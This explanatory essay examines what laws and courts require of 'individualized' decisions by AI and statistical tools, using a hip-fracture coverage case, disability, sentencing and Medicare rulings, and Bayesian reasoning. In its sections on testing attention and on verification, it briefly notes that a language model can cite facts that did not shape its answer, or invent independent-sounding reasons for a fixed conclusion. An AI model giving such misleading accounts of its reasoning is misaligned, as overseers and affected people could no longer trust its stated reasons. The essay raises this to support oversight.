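# Individualized Assessment by AI Decision Systems: What the Law Demands, How to Test for It, and When Statistics Are Enough

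## What individualized assessment asks of a decision maker

An individualized assessment is a decision about a person that a law or ruling requires to be based on that person's own facts. American courts and regulators impose this requirement, in varying words, in matters of disability, criminal sentencing, public benefits and medical coverage. The people who decide these matters increasingly use population-trained models, which are systems that learned their outputs from data about many other people or cases. Some critics think such models are incompatible with individualized assessment. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes argues that the spread of predictive algorithms in the courts is incompatible with individualized justice, because the authority of these algorithms rests on knowledge of populations, while the law's authority has come from examining the individual closely.

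That is hard to judge without knowing what "individualized" means. The word has at least four meanings, and a decision can satisfy one while failing another.

### An invented case

A woman of 82 breaks her hip, has surgery, and moves from the hospital to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. Her insurer will pay for as long as the stay is a medical necessity, the standard care must meet before an insurer or a public program covers it. A tool trained on the records of past patients predicts a stay of 17 days. On day 12 a nurse writes in the chart that the patient has begun to cough when she drinks, which she did not do before the operation. On day 16 a reviewer at the insurer has to decide whether to stop payment the next day.

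The nurse's note matters medically because patients who have trouble swallowing may inhale food or liquid or become undernourished. *Speech language pathology evaluation is associated with decreased mortality* (Vennitti, Boyapati and colleagues, 2025) describes how a speech-language pathologist examines these patients and prescribes a suitable diet. *Factors associated with postoperative dysphagia in older adults with hip fracture* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links the condition to longer hospital stays and delayed rehabilitation, and notes that clinicians often miss it.

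The note may matter to coverage too. Suppose the insurer follows the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, which pays for such a stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation daily. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) lists help with eating as a personal service that ordinarily does not count as skilled, but under the current text, eCFR's *Criteria for skilled services and the need for skilled services*, "special medical complications" can make it skilled. This does not settle the patient's case, since her trouble may pass within two days on softer food. But her trouble is a case-specific fact, meaning a fact about this person that bears on the right decision under the governing rule, and a reviewer who never considers it has left out something that could have mattered.

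### How the tool arrives at 17 days

Suppose the tool finds six past patients of about the same age with a broken hip and similar mobility. They stayed 12, 14, 15, 17, 19 and 25 days, an average of 17. Commercial tools use far more records. MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018) describes one, nH Predict, which drew on 4 million patient records that its maker had been collecting since the mid-1990s. Its report on each patient included sex, date of birth, main diagnosis group and usual living arrangements, along with scores for mobility, daily activity and cognition that came from the data of similar patients. MedCity News called the resulting care plan "personalized", and in one sense it was.

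The six patients are the reference class, the group whose record the tool uses to judge one of its members. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that group. Two of the six stayed longer than 17 days, so the base rate of a longer stay is one in three. The base rate and the average stay both depend on who is in the group. If only the 25-day patient had trouble swallowing, the average for hip-fracture patients with trouble swallowing is 25 days, based on one person. Researchers routinely choose between wide and narrow classes. In *A multi-outcome prognostic model for older adults admitted to skilled nursing facilities*, Deardorff, Gan and colleagues (2025) built separate models for patients with hip or femur fractures and for patients with strokes, instead of pooling everyone who goes from a hospital to a nursing facility.

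A decision maker who narrows the class still has to compare people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a skilled driver who must pay more for car insurance because the car is a red sports car, a type with many accidents. The insurer can install a recording device and lower the price for careful driving, but it can interpret the recordings only by comparing them with other drivers' recordings.

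Predictions of this kind are also judged only on average. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, makes this point about the problems studied by Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared statistical with clinical prediction in the 1950s, and notes that they also involve a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable facts. A tool that predicts 17 days for all six patients does well by that measure, even though it is eight days off for one of them.

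That patient is an exception, a person whom an otherwise good general rule does not fit. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) observe that every rule has exceptions and that different rules have different ones. Nobody can list them beforehand, since anyone who could would correct the rule. They give four ways in which exceptions arise, any of which could apply to the hip-fracture patient. People like her may be rare in the training records, which is a real danger with a condition that clinicians often miss. The formula may be too simple to capture how swallowing and walking interact in recovery. The records may come from places or years in which facilities worked differently. Or the fact that sets her apart may be missing from the data, so that the model groups her with patients who only look the same.

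### Fixed-input scores and language models

The last of those problems is built into a fixed-input score, a model that reads a set list of fields about a person and returns a number. A good published example is the work of Deardorff, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *An Updated Mortality and Community Discharge Prognostic Model for Older Adults*. It estimates the chance that a nursing-facility patient will die within six months and the chance of a successful return home (it does not predict days of stay), and it learned from the records of 426,680 patients. The method is logistic regression. Each field gets a value *x* and a weight *b*; the model adds up

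*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

and turns the sum into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Training means finding the weights that best match what happened to the patients in the records. After that the weights stay put, and a new patient's entries go into the same formula.

The fields are age, sex, enrollment in Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes), type of admission, length of the hospital stay, main diagnosis, earlier hospitalizations and chronic conditions, plus six items from a nursing assessment: a daily-activities score, cognitive status, urinary incontinence, bowel incontinence, oxygen use and balance while walking. Deardorff and colleagues also considered delirium, shortness of breath and pressure ulcers, but left them out to keep the calculator compact. A broken hip is entered as "injury" because clinicians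 had found finer diagnosis categories hard to determine. On the public version, ePrognosis' *Deardorff Post-acute SNF Mortality and Home Discharge Index*, a user can tick weight loss, dementia or paralysis, but not trouble swallowing.

So the formula has no *x* for the nurse's note. Two patients with the same entries get the same probability, whatever else is true of them. The note could affect the probability indirectly, because eating is one of the seven activities in the daily-activities score, and a patient who now needs help at meals would score differently. But the formula would then treat her the same as a patient with the same total who eats without difficulty and needs more help with dressing.

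This older complaint about automated decisions predates machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system for deciding who could have a state-paid caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and an assessor entered that an amputee had none. People who face such a system can offer only evidence that fits a predefined field, so the system may have no place to record a fact that would change any human reviewer's mind. A human clerk who may only tick boxes on a form is in much the same position. Cen and Raghavan made the point about learned rules in 2022, writing that a judge who hears that a defendant has dependents can take account of it immediately, whereas "most (if not all) data-driven rules have fixed inputs".

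That was a fair description of the tools then in use, but it does not describe a language model, which reads free text, such as a whole case file, and can write a decision with reasons. Like the score, a language model is trained on data from a population. It learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous number of documents, and its developers then refine it for particular tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, calls this second stage "post-training". Whatever the model has learned about hip fractures comes from what people wrote about other patients. But if it is given the chart, its input includes the nurse's sentence about coughing, without anyone having had to foresee it.

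A language model can take in a fact that nobody listed in advance, but the fact may not change its answer. A model that has read a note saying the patient coughs when she drinks may write "17 days", just as it would without the note, because most of the hip-fracture cases in its training data went that way. A fixed-input score also ignores the note, and its list of fields makes that plain, whereas nobody can tell just by looking at a language model whether the note affected its answer.

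A decision system can include a language model and still be a fixed-input score. In NYU Langone's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress*, a generative model reads each long admission note and extracts information on seven risk factors, which other models use to predict where the patient will go after the hospital. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) uses a language model only to fill in the fields of established clinical scores, and ordinary code does the scoring. Such designs are easier to audit, which is a good reason to use them. But if swallowing is not among the seven factors or the score's fields, information about it is lost at the first step and cannot affect the decision.

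### Four things "individualized" can mean

Someone who demands an individualized decision for the hip-fracture patient may be demanding any of the following:

1. Attention: the decider looks at her facts.
2. Responsiveness: those facts can change the outcome.
3. Yielding: a general rule gives way where it does not fit her.
4. A hearing: she gets a chance to put her case, and reasons for the result.

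Attention is the weakest of these demands, and an observer can confirm it only in part. An observer can easily check what went into the system. If the insurer sent the model a two-line summary instead of the chart, or if the score has no field for swallowing, neither a person nor the model looked at the note. If the note did go in, an observer can change it and see whether the answer changes. A different answer shows that the model used the note, but the same answer could mean either that the model ignored the note or that it gave the note too little weight to change the answer. Checking whether the model's written reasons mention swallowing doesn't settle which happened, since a model can mention a fact that had no influence on its conclusion.

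Relevant facts may also be missing from the record. A chart that does not mention swallowing is different from one that records normal swallowing, which is why Vera Zúñiga insists on keeping "unknown" apart from "absent." A careful human reviewer who found nothing about swallowing might call the facility. Attention in that fuller sense includes asking for missing information, which some systems can do.

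Responsiveness can be tested because it is a matter of behavior. A tester can give the system two versions of the file, one with the nurse's note and one without, and compare the answers. The change must go in the right direction. A model that cut the predicted stay to 14 days when the note about coughing was added would be responding to the fact, but in the wrong way. The system must also show invariance, which means that its output stays the same when only a fact that should not matter changes. If a different surname moves the prediction as much as the swallowing trouble does, the model's sensitivity to the note does not count in its favor.

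A relevant fact need not change every decision. Vera Zúñiga counts an unknown fact as relevant to a decision if its value could change the resulting category, given what else might be true. The example is HEART, a score for chest pain on which 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. A blood test for heart damage can add at most 2 points. It can therefore move a patient who already has 2 points from low to moderate risk, but it cannot change the category of a patient who has none. Similarly, in the nursing stay case, if the 82-year-old were already receiving daily intravenous injections, which the Code of Federal Regulations counts as skilled nursing, the insurer might have to keep paying with or without the swallowing trouble. A model that gave the same answer both times would then be right.

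Yielding requires more than responsiveness, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the insurer's working rule is to pay for the predicted number of days, and the model raises its prediction from 17 to 19 after reading the note. The fact in the note has changed the outcome, but the insurer is still applying the rule. The rule yields only if the reviewer, or the model, sets aside the predicted number of days and assesses whether this patient needs daily skilled care. The current Medicare text gives an example of a rule with a built-in exception. A plaster cast on a leg does not usually require skilled care, but it may if the patient already has an acute skin condition.

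One can test for this too from the system's behavior, by constructing cases in which the reason for the rule has plainly lapsed and seeing whether the system still applies it. The test must also include cases that the rule fits, because a system that abandons its rule at every unusual detail is not recognizing exceptions. Cen and Raghavan would add that the patient does not have to show that the prediction was wrong. If payment stops and she goes home on day 17, nobody will learn how she would have done with another week of care. But one can judge whether the insurer was careful enough, given the harm at stake, in ruling out that she was an exception.

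The demand for a hearing is separate. Suppose the model responds to the note correctly, sets the 17-day rule aside and recommends another two weeks. The patient may still never have learned that a review was under way, or had a chance to say that the coughing was worse at night. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats these protections as features of the institution rather than of any decision maker's thinking. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that we require reasons from human officials because their thinking is inscrutable, not because we expect them to describe it accurately. A language model can produce a page of reasons in seconds, but test files can't show whether the insurer's procedures got those reasons to the patient before the money stopped, or gave the person who read her reply the power to reverse the decision.

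## What statutes, regulations and courts require

A hearing does not guarantee the other kinds of individual judgment. Gene Arline taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, from 1966 to 1979. She was hospitalized with tuberculosis in 1957, went into remission for twenty years, and relapsed three times in 1977 and 1978. The school board held a hearing and then dismissed her because the disease kept coming back. She sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids programs that receive federal money to exclude an "otherwise qualified" person solely because of a disability. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* in 1987, the trial court had still not determined whether she was contagious when she lost her job.

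### Disability and employment

The Court sent the case back for an "individualized inquiry." Using a list from a brief by the American Medical Association, it told the trial court to find out how the disease spreads, how long a carrier stays infectious, how much it could harm others, and how likely transmission and harm are. The trial court then had to decide whether the school board could reasonably accommodate her.

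Much of this knowledge is about groups. The probability that Gene Arline would transmit tuberculosis has to come from experience with other carriers, a reference class, because examining her alone cannot show how the disease spreads. The Court objected to stopping there. It reasoned that the danger some people with contagious diseases pose does not justify withholding the law's protection from all of them, because their condition would then never be evaluated in light of medical evidence. The inquiry requires attention to her medical facts, and it requires responsiveness because the findings decide whether she is qualified. The question about accommodation adds some yielding. A model trained on the records of infected teachers could help estimate the probability of transmission. But if it had a field for "history of tuberculosis" and none for the latest laboratory culture, it would treat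 Arline in 1970, when she was well, the same as Arline in November 1978.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and its regulations later adopted this analysis, as the Great Lakes ADA Center's *Direct Threat under the ADA* (2018) recounts. An employer may turn away a person who poses a "direct threat", which the *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA* define as a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate or reduce. The employer must establish the threat through "an individualized assessment of the individual's present ability" to do the essential work safely. The word "present" is awkward for predictive models, because a score that forecasts which workers will decline over the next five years does not measure whether this worker can do the job now.

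Under the definition of "direct threat", the assessment must rest on a reasonable medical judgment that relies on current medical knowledge "and/or" the best available objective evidence. An employer might read "and/or" as permission to rely only on the medical literature about a diagnosis. But the *Title I Technical Assistance Manual*, guidance from the federal agency that enforces the employment rules, requires evidence about the particular person's ability, not assumptions about their disability or disability in general. Although guidance does not bind courts as a regulation does, this reading fits the regulation's wording about the individual better than the employer's does. Under the *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, an employer who finds a direct threat must still look for an accommodation before refusing to hire. The eCFR's *Direct threat*, NASA's rule for organizations it funds, also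 requires an individualized assessment in the text current in July 2026.

These requirements still apply when software makes the decision. The ADA's provision on employers' defenses, reproduced by the disability research center ILRU, covers any "qualification standards, tests, or selection criteria" that tend to screen out people with disabilities. A hiring model is a selection criterion in the ordinary sense of the term, so an employer who uses one must be able to show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would let the rejected person do the work.

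The U.S. Supreme Court's *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001) contains the fullest treatment of a rule yielding to an individual's circumstances. Martin, a professional golfer, had a circulatory disorder that had withered his right leg. He asked to ride in a cart during the last stage of a qualifying tournament, where players had to walk, and he sent detailed medical records. The Tour refused to review them. It argued that waiving the rule for any player for any reason would "fundamentally alter" the competition, which the ADA does not require. Arnold Palmer, Jack Nicklaus and Ken Venturi testified that fatigue can be critical in a tournament, but none gave an opinion on whether a cart would give Martin an advantage.

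The trial judge looked at Martin's own circumstances. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk more than a mile a round, in pain and at risk of breaking his shin, and the judge found that he tired more than able-bodied players who walked the whole course. The walking rule was meant to tire players. Because Martin would be tired even with a cart, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that letting him ride would not defeat the rule's purpose and that the Tour should have allowed it.

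The Tour would still have lost even if the three champions had been right about golfers in general. A model trained on thousands of tournament rounds might estimate precisely how many strokes a cart saves the average professional, but that estimate would have been irrelevant. To decide correctly whether to make an exception to a rule, a decision maker has to know the rule's purpose and whether that purpose applies to the person asking.

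The U.S. Supreme Court limited the duty to peripheral rules, because waiving an essential rule would fundamentally alter the game no matter who asked. The majority acknowledged that individual attention is a burden, but thought Congress meant the Tour to bear it for "the handful of requests" it might get. An agency with millions of files has a stronger argument about burden than the Tour had. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the inquiry misconceived because the rules of a game are arbitrary and no court can declare one of them inessential. That objection is reasonable for golf but weaker where a rule has a stated purpose outside itself, such as keeping roads safe or paying only for care that patients need.

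### A truck driver's eyesight

Canadian law places a similar duty on licensing authorities and requires them to prove that they could not have tested people individually. Terry Grismer drove a mining truck in British Columbia until a stroke in 1984 took away most of his left peripheral vision. The province's Superintendent of Motor Vehicles cancelled his license under a rule that excluded everyone with that condition. According to the Council of Canadians with Disabilities' *Grismer Case Factum*, officials took the rule's standards, which were not regulations, from a guide for physicians.

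In 1999 a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the rule was rationally connected to road safety and that the Superintendent had acted in good faith. The rule failed because a total exclusion was not reasonably necessary, and the Superintendent had not shown that individual testing would cause undue hardship. In *Determining fitness to drive*, Gillespie (2010) summarized the ruling for the province's doctors as requiring licensing authorities to decide on functional capacity and not simply on a diagnosis.

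The same office was slow to apply this, as the Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *HMTQ v. Bolster & BC Human Rights Tribunal* (2005) shows. William Bolster had mild atrophy of the optic nerves from birth and saw at about 20/70 with both eyes, which was below the standard. He still passed his road tests, got a commercial license in 1985, and drove heavy trucks for about thirteen years, including six months at an average of 10,000 miles a month without an accident. In 1998 a doctor who had examined him for a trucking company reported his eyesight to the Superintendent. The doctor added that he did not consider Bolster a danger and that a road test might be a fair way to assess him. The Superintendent's medical reviewer, a retired doctor with no specialty in eyes, recommended cancellation solely because Bolster did not meet the standard. The office cancelled the license in October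 without giving notice or contacting Bolster or his doctors.

So far this is a plain failure of both attention and the hearing. After Bolster protested, the office sent his driving record to an eye surgeon, who replied that "regardless of the driving history" he could not believe a person with this eyesight and diagnosis could drive safely. His reasons were about the class: he wrote that anyone with optic atrophy and vision this poor would also have reduced color vision, reduced contrast sensitivity and slower visual responses. The surgeon's review showed attention without responsiveness, because he had the facts of Bolster's case in front of him but, by his own account, they could not have changed his answer.

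Two ophthalmologists on a review board did give the record some weight. They would let Bolster drive a car but not a truck, although much of the record came from driving trucks. The office then restricted him to driving in daylight. It lifted that restriction in November 2002, sixteen months after an optometrist reported that Bolster saw better at night than by day.

The Superintendent approved an individualized driving assessment only after Bolster complained to the province's human rights commission in January 2003. Bolster was to pay the estimated cost of $1,145, which he could not afford. About five weeks before the hearing of his complaint, the Superintendent offered to pay. Bolster took the assessment and in February 2004 got back the license he had lost in 1998, with the same restrictions as before. The tribunal awarded him about $142,000 in lost wages. The province challenged the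 award in court, lost, and appealed again. According to vLex's summary, the province argued that the Superintendent had followed the provincial Court of Appeal's earlier decision in Grismer's case, which stood until the Supreme Court of Canada overturned it in December 1999.

Seven doctors gave opinions on Bolster's file before anyone tested his driving in a truck. That new observation resolved the matter. A model that only scores existing records cannot supply one, however good its predictions, though a language model could at least recommend a road test, as the first doctor did. The observation does not have to be infallible. In a later case, the Supreme Court of Canada again objected to a blanket exclusion, this time one affecting people with mental disorders. A speaker in Parliament quoted the majority as saying, "Individual assessment does not need to perfectly predict risk" (openparliament.ca).

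### Averages by sex and by age

In all these cases, the authority either had a poor generalization or applied a decent one to someone it did not fit. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the generalization was true. The department's pension plan covered about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Mortality tables and the department's own experience showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more, as the Court acknowledged. The department therefore made women contribute more than men, 15 percent more according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Women's greater longevity raises equality issue*.

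The Court ruled for the women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination against any *individual* because of that individual's sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and a woman who would die at 70 had been paying for other women's longer lives.

*Manhart* is a standard authority for treating people as individuals, but it requires only invariance, meaning that an employee's sex must make no difference to the contribution. It imposes none of the four demands from the hip-fracture case. The department did not have to look at any woman's health, respond to it, make exceptions or hold hearings. It could comply by charging everyone one rate. Suppose all employees earn the same and each man pays $100 a month, so that each woman pays $115. The fund collects $1,230,000 a month from 12,000 people, and a single rate of $102.50 would raise the same sum. Under that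 rate the department uses less information about each contributor than before, and a wider reference class. Invariance makes *Manhart* the easiest of these rulings to check in software, at least where sex is an explicit input.

*Manhart* does not establish a general right to be judged individually rather than by group averages, because it rests on a statute about sex. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires very little of a law challenged only for drawing a crude line by age. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld compulsory retirement for state police officers at 50, although a professor of medicine had testified that an individual officer's risk of heart failure could be evaluated through a number of detailed studies. Three years later, in *Vance v. Bradley*, the Court allowed compulsory retirement at 60 for American diplomats.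 It held that equal protection does not require a perfect rule, even if the rule covers some people it should not and misses others, and that legislative convenience can justify some imprecision. An officer of 51 in perfect health therefore has no constitutional right to be assessed individually. The duty to assess individuals comes from particular laws about particular decisions, so whoever deploys a model has to find out which of them applies.

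### Criminal sentencing

The Constitution requires individual judgment before a state may execute someone. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the mandatory sentence for first-degree murder. Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, it rejected a death penalty law that limited judges to a short list of mitigating circumstances. Sandra Lockett, aged 21, had waited in the getaway car while an accomplice killed a pawnbroker, and neither her age nor her minor part in the crime was on the list in its own right. The Ohio law was in effect a score with fixed inputs that a judge filled in. Since *Lockett*, the judge or jury in a capital case must be free to consider anything about the defendant or the crime that the defense offers as a reason for mercy. A system with fixed inputs could not meet this requirement alone, because the relevant facts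 are not listed in advance.

*Miller v. Alabama* (2012) extended part of this to defendants who were under 18 at the time of the crime. A state may not make life without parole mandatory for them, and the sentencer must consider their youth. But in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) the Court held that the judge need not find that a young defendant is beyond rehabilitation or explain on the record how youth affected the sentence. A procedure that leaves the judge free to consider youth is enough, even if it provides no way to tell whether the judge did so.

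For ordinary sentences, the demand for individualized assessment comes largely from state law. On the use of algorithms in sentencing, lawyers on both sides still cite the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial product made by Northpointe that draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rates the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offense and of a violent offense on three bars, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision and "the risk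 assessment tools", and imposed two consecutive sentences with a total of six years of confinement.

Loomis objected, among other things, that the judge had sentenced him on group data. The court did not dispute that the data described groups. It quoted Northpointe's guide, which says that risk assessment predicts the behavior of groups. It also quoted the state corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offense. The justices agreed that it would violate due process if such a score were the determinative factor. But they held that a score considered along with other factors gives the judge more complete information, and so helps the judge reach an individualized sentence. They expected judges to discount the score where it did not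 fit the defendant. Unlike Geddes, the Wisconsin justices thought such algorithms compatible with individualized justice, so long as a judge weighs the score before deciding the sentence.

This is a sensible account of evidence, since a judge who hears that a defendant failed on parole five times also reasons from what usually happens with such people. But the rules that the court built on it are hard to reconcile. A judge may use the score as a relevant factor in diverting a low-risk offender from prison, in assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and in setting the terms of supervision. A judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely. Yet diverting someone from prison means deciding whether that person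 goes to prison. The two lists are consistent only if "determine" means something like "settle unaided", and then much depends on a distinction in the judge's own reasoning. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin was doubtful about the ruling, saying that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the instructions.

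The court also required written warnings in every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score. Judges must learn that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population;
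- its makers intended it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

These facts are useful, but a judge who reads them still does not know how much to discount a score of eight out of ten. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted sentencing courts to make a fuller record of the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017) reports that she also criticized her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief when they had difficulty understanding such tools. The majority said it could not judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited.

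The trial judge in *Loomis* said at a hearing after the sentencing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that statement to conclude that he had given the score little or no weight. His statement is a claim about responsiveness. With a model, one could check such a claim by deleting the score from the file and running the case again, but nobody can do that with a judge who has already seen the score. The judge may well have been right, given Loomis's record. If so, the Supreme Court never had to decide whether a sentence is still individualized when a score does change it.

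The ruling also departs from *Manhart*. COMPAS takes sex into account, and Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which statistics on young men's drinking failed to justify an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The Wisconsin justices replied that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. The Los Angeles department had also defended its practice as accurate in *Manhart*. The legal difference is that Loomis relied on due process. He brought no claim under an employment statute and no equal protection claim, which would have given the court a harder case.

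The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based *solely* on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The Act therefore requires the decision to consider some fact about the person's conduct, but it does not specify how much weight that fact must carry.

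### Medical coverage

Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", a phrase that specifies no procedure. Reviewers who handle thousands of claims have long made up shortcuts to apply it. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1986), a federal court in Connecticut ruled against such shortcuts, which it called "rules of thumb". Medicare's reviewers had been denying physical therapy to nursing-facility patients based on informal presumptions, without considering each patient's condition. Patients could make much the same complaint today against an insurer that relied on a predicted length of stay.

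The modern version applies to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. A federal regulation for plan years from 2024, 42 C.F.R. 422.101(c), requires insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on factors including the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare explained how this applies to software. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*, a notice from the association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, summarizes the guidance. Insurers may use algorithms and AI to assist in coverage decisions, but these may not override the standards for medical necessity. An algorithm does not comply if it bases decisions on "a larger data set instead of" the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes.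 Insurers also may not use AI to decide on a hospital admission without considering factors specific to the patient.

If the insurer stops paying for the patient with the broken hip on day 17 because the tool predicted 17 days, and nobody has opened her chart, it has broken the rule. Under the agency's memo, a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care in a nursing facility, and the insurer must reassess the patient's condition before it gives notice. The insurer must therefore consider her condition and yield to it to some extent, since the governing question is whether she needs daily skilled care, and the answer overrides the prediction. If a reviewer opens the chart, reads that she coughs when she drinks, and stops payment on day 17 anyway, the decision may be right, provided softer food has solved the problem. The reviewer may also have just glanced at the chart and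 followed the tool. The rule's words "instead of" apply only to an insurer that leaves the chart out.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has the same structure. An insurer's AI tool must base its determination on the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and may not base it "solely on a group dataset". Only a licensed professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and how well this protects patients depends on how those reviewers behave in practice. Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Maryland adopted the clause on group datasets. Nebraska barred insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial for lack of medical necessity. Texas went further and barred automated systems from making such adverse decisions even in part, while Arizona required a medical director to review each denial individually from July 2026.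 Congress was still considering AI legislation when KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reviewed the federal and state protections in May 2026.

The word "solely" makes the California law's protection weak. Any language model that receives the patient's chart has a basis other than its training data, and so does a score with one field for the patient's mobility. A tool that starts from the 17-day average and adds a tenth of a day if the patient has trouble swallowing does not rely solely on a group dataset. It responds to a fact about her case, and in the right direction, but the extra tenth of a day will never change a decision that an insurer makes in whole days. A court might find that such a tool violates the spirit of the law, but the statute does not specify how much influence the patient's own facts must have.

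### How anyone would know

An outsider could verify compliance with a few of these authorities. The Canadian cases are the easiest to verify, because the question is whether the agency gave the driver a road test. *Arline* lists required findings, and the Supreme Court could see from the file that several were missing. Compliance with *Manhart* can be checked with arithmetic. These requirements all concern procedure, except that *Manhart* bans one input.

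Courts generally assess responsiveness and yielding, which matter most once a model has the whole file, by looking at the decision maker's written reasons. A Wisconsin judge, for example, must name factors besides the risk score that independently support the sentence. This requirement constrains a judge somewhat, because the judge has to find such factors and state them publicly, but it hardly constrains a language model, which can produce independent-sounding factors for whatever conclusion it has reached.

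Of the sources covered here, *Loomis* comes closest to providing a numerical benchmark. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with an actuarial risk assessment in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the assessment does not account for. An office that recorded no disagreements in 1,000 files, when about 100 would be expected, would need to explain why. But staff could also reach 100 by overriding scores at random, and most of the people whose scores were wrong would then be among the other 900.

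## What mathematics says about predictions for one person

To override the right 100 scores out of 1,000, corrections staff would need to know how strongly an unusual fact counts against a score. Bayes' theorem shows how much a new fact should change a probability.

Suppose that 95 percent of hip-fracture patients with a certain profile no longer need skilled care by day 17. The odds that such a patient is ready to leave are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. On day 16 the reviewer finds a fact in the chart that is 100 times as common among patients who are not ready as among patients who are. (A new cough would not be nearly that telling, but a pneumonia that began that morning might be.) Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two frequencies:

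19/1 × 1/100 = 0.19

Odds of 0.19 to 1 are the same as a probability of 0.19/1.19, or about 16 percent. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 20,000 patients with this profile, 19,000 are ready and 1,000 are not. If the fact turns up in 95 of the ready patients and 500 of the others, then 95 of the 595 patients who have it are ready, or about 16 percent.

A model that reads about the pneumonia and still gives the patient a 95 percent chance of being ready has made a statistical error. It has used only the base rate, when it also needed to consider how often pneumonia occurs among patients who are ready and among those who are not.

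The same rule limits how much a fact should count. If coughing is three times as common among patients who are not ready as among those who are, the odds of being ready fall from 19:1 to 19:3, and the probability of being ready is still 86 percent. A single fact makes "not ready" more likely than "ready" only if it is more than 19 times as common among patients who are not ready. The reviewer also can't simply multiply the odds for every fact in the chart, because that works only when the facts are independent of one another within each group of patients. Coughing, weight loss and refused drinks may all come from one swallowing problem.

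So Bayes' rule requires a prediction to change with evidence about the person, and it determines by how much. But it does not supply the numbers that go into the calculation. The figure of 100 is a claim about other patients, and somebody has to decide which patients to count.

### Choosing the group

Philosophers and statisticians call the choice among a person's many possible groups the reference class problem. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates it with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can match Sam to other people by age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and use their death rate. But the matching may leave out something the insurer knows about Sam.

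Adding characteristics makes the group more like Sam but also smaller. If a proportion *p* of *n* people have some outcome, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the rate in the sample and the rate in the whole population, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a rate of 30 percent, the standard error of the estimate is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 people, 1.4 points with 1,000, 4.6 points with 100 and 14 points with 10. If three of ten closely matched patients stayed longer than 17 days, the true rate for patients like them could easily be 16 or 44 percent.

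A large sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts in more than half the American states use when deciding on bail. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in those data. A defendant in Chicago belongs to both populations, and the 1.5 million cases make the estimate of the national rate very precise but no more suitable for him. The Wisconsin judges had the same worry about COMPAS's national sample.

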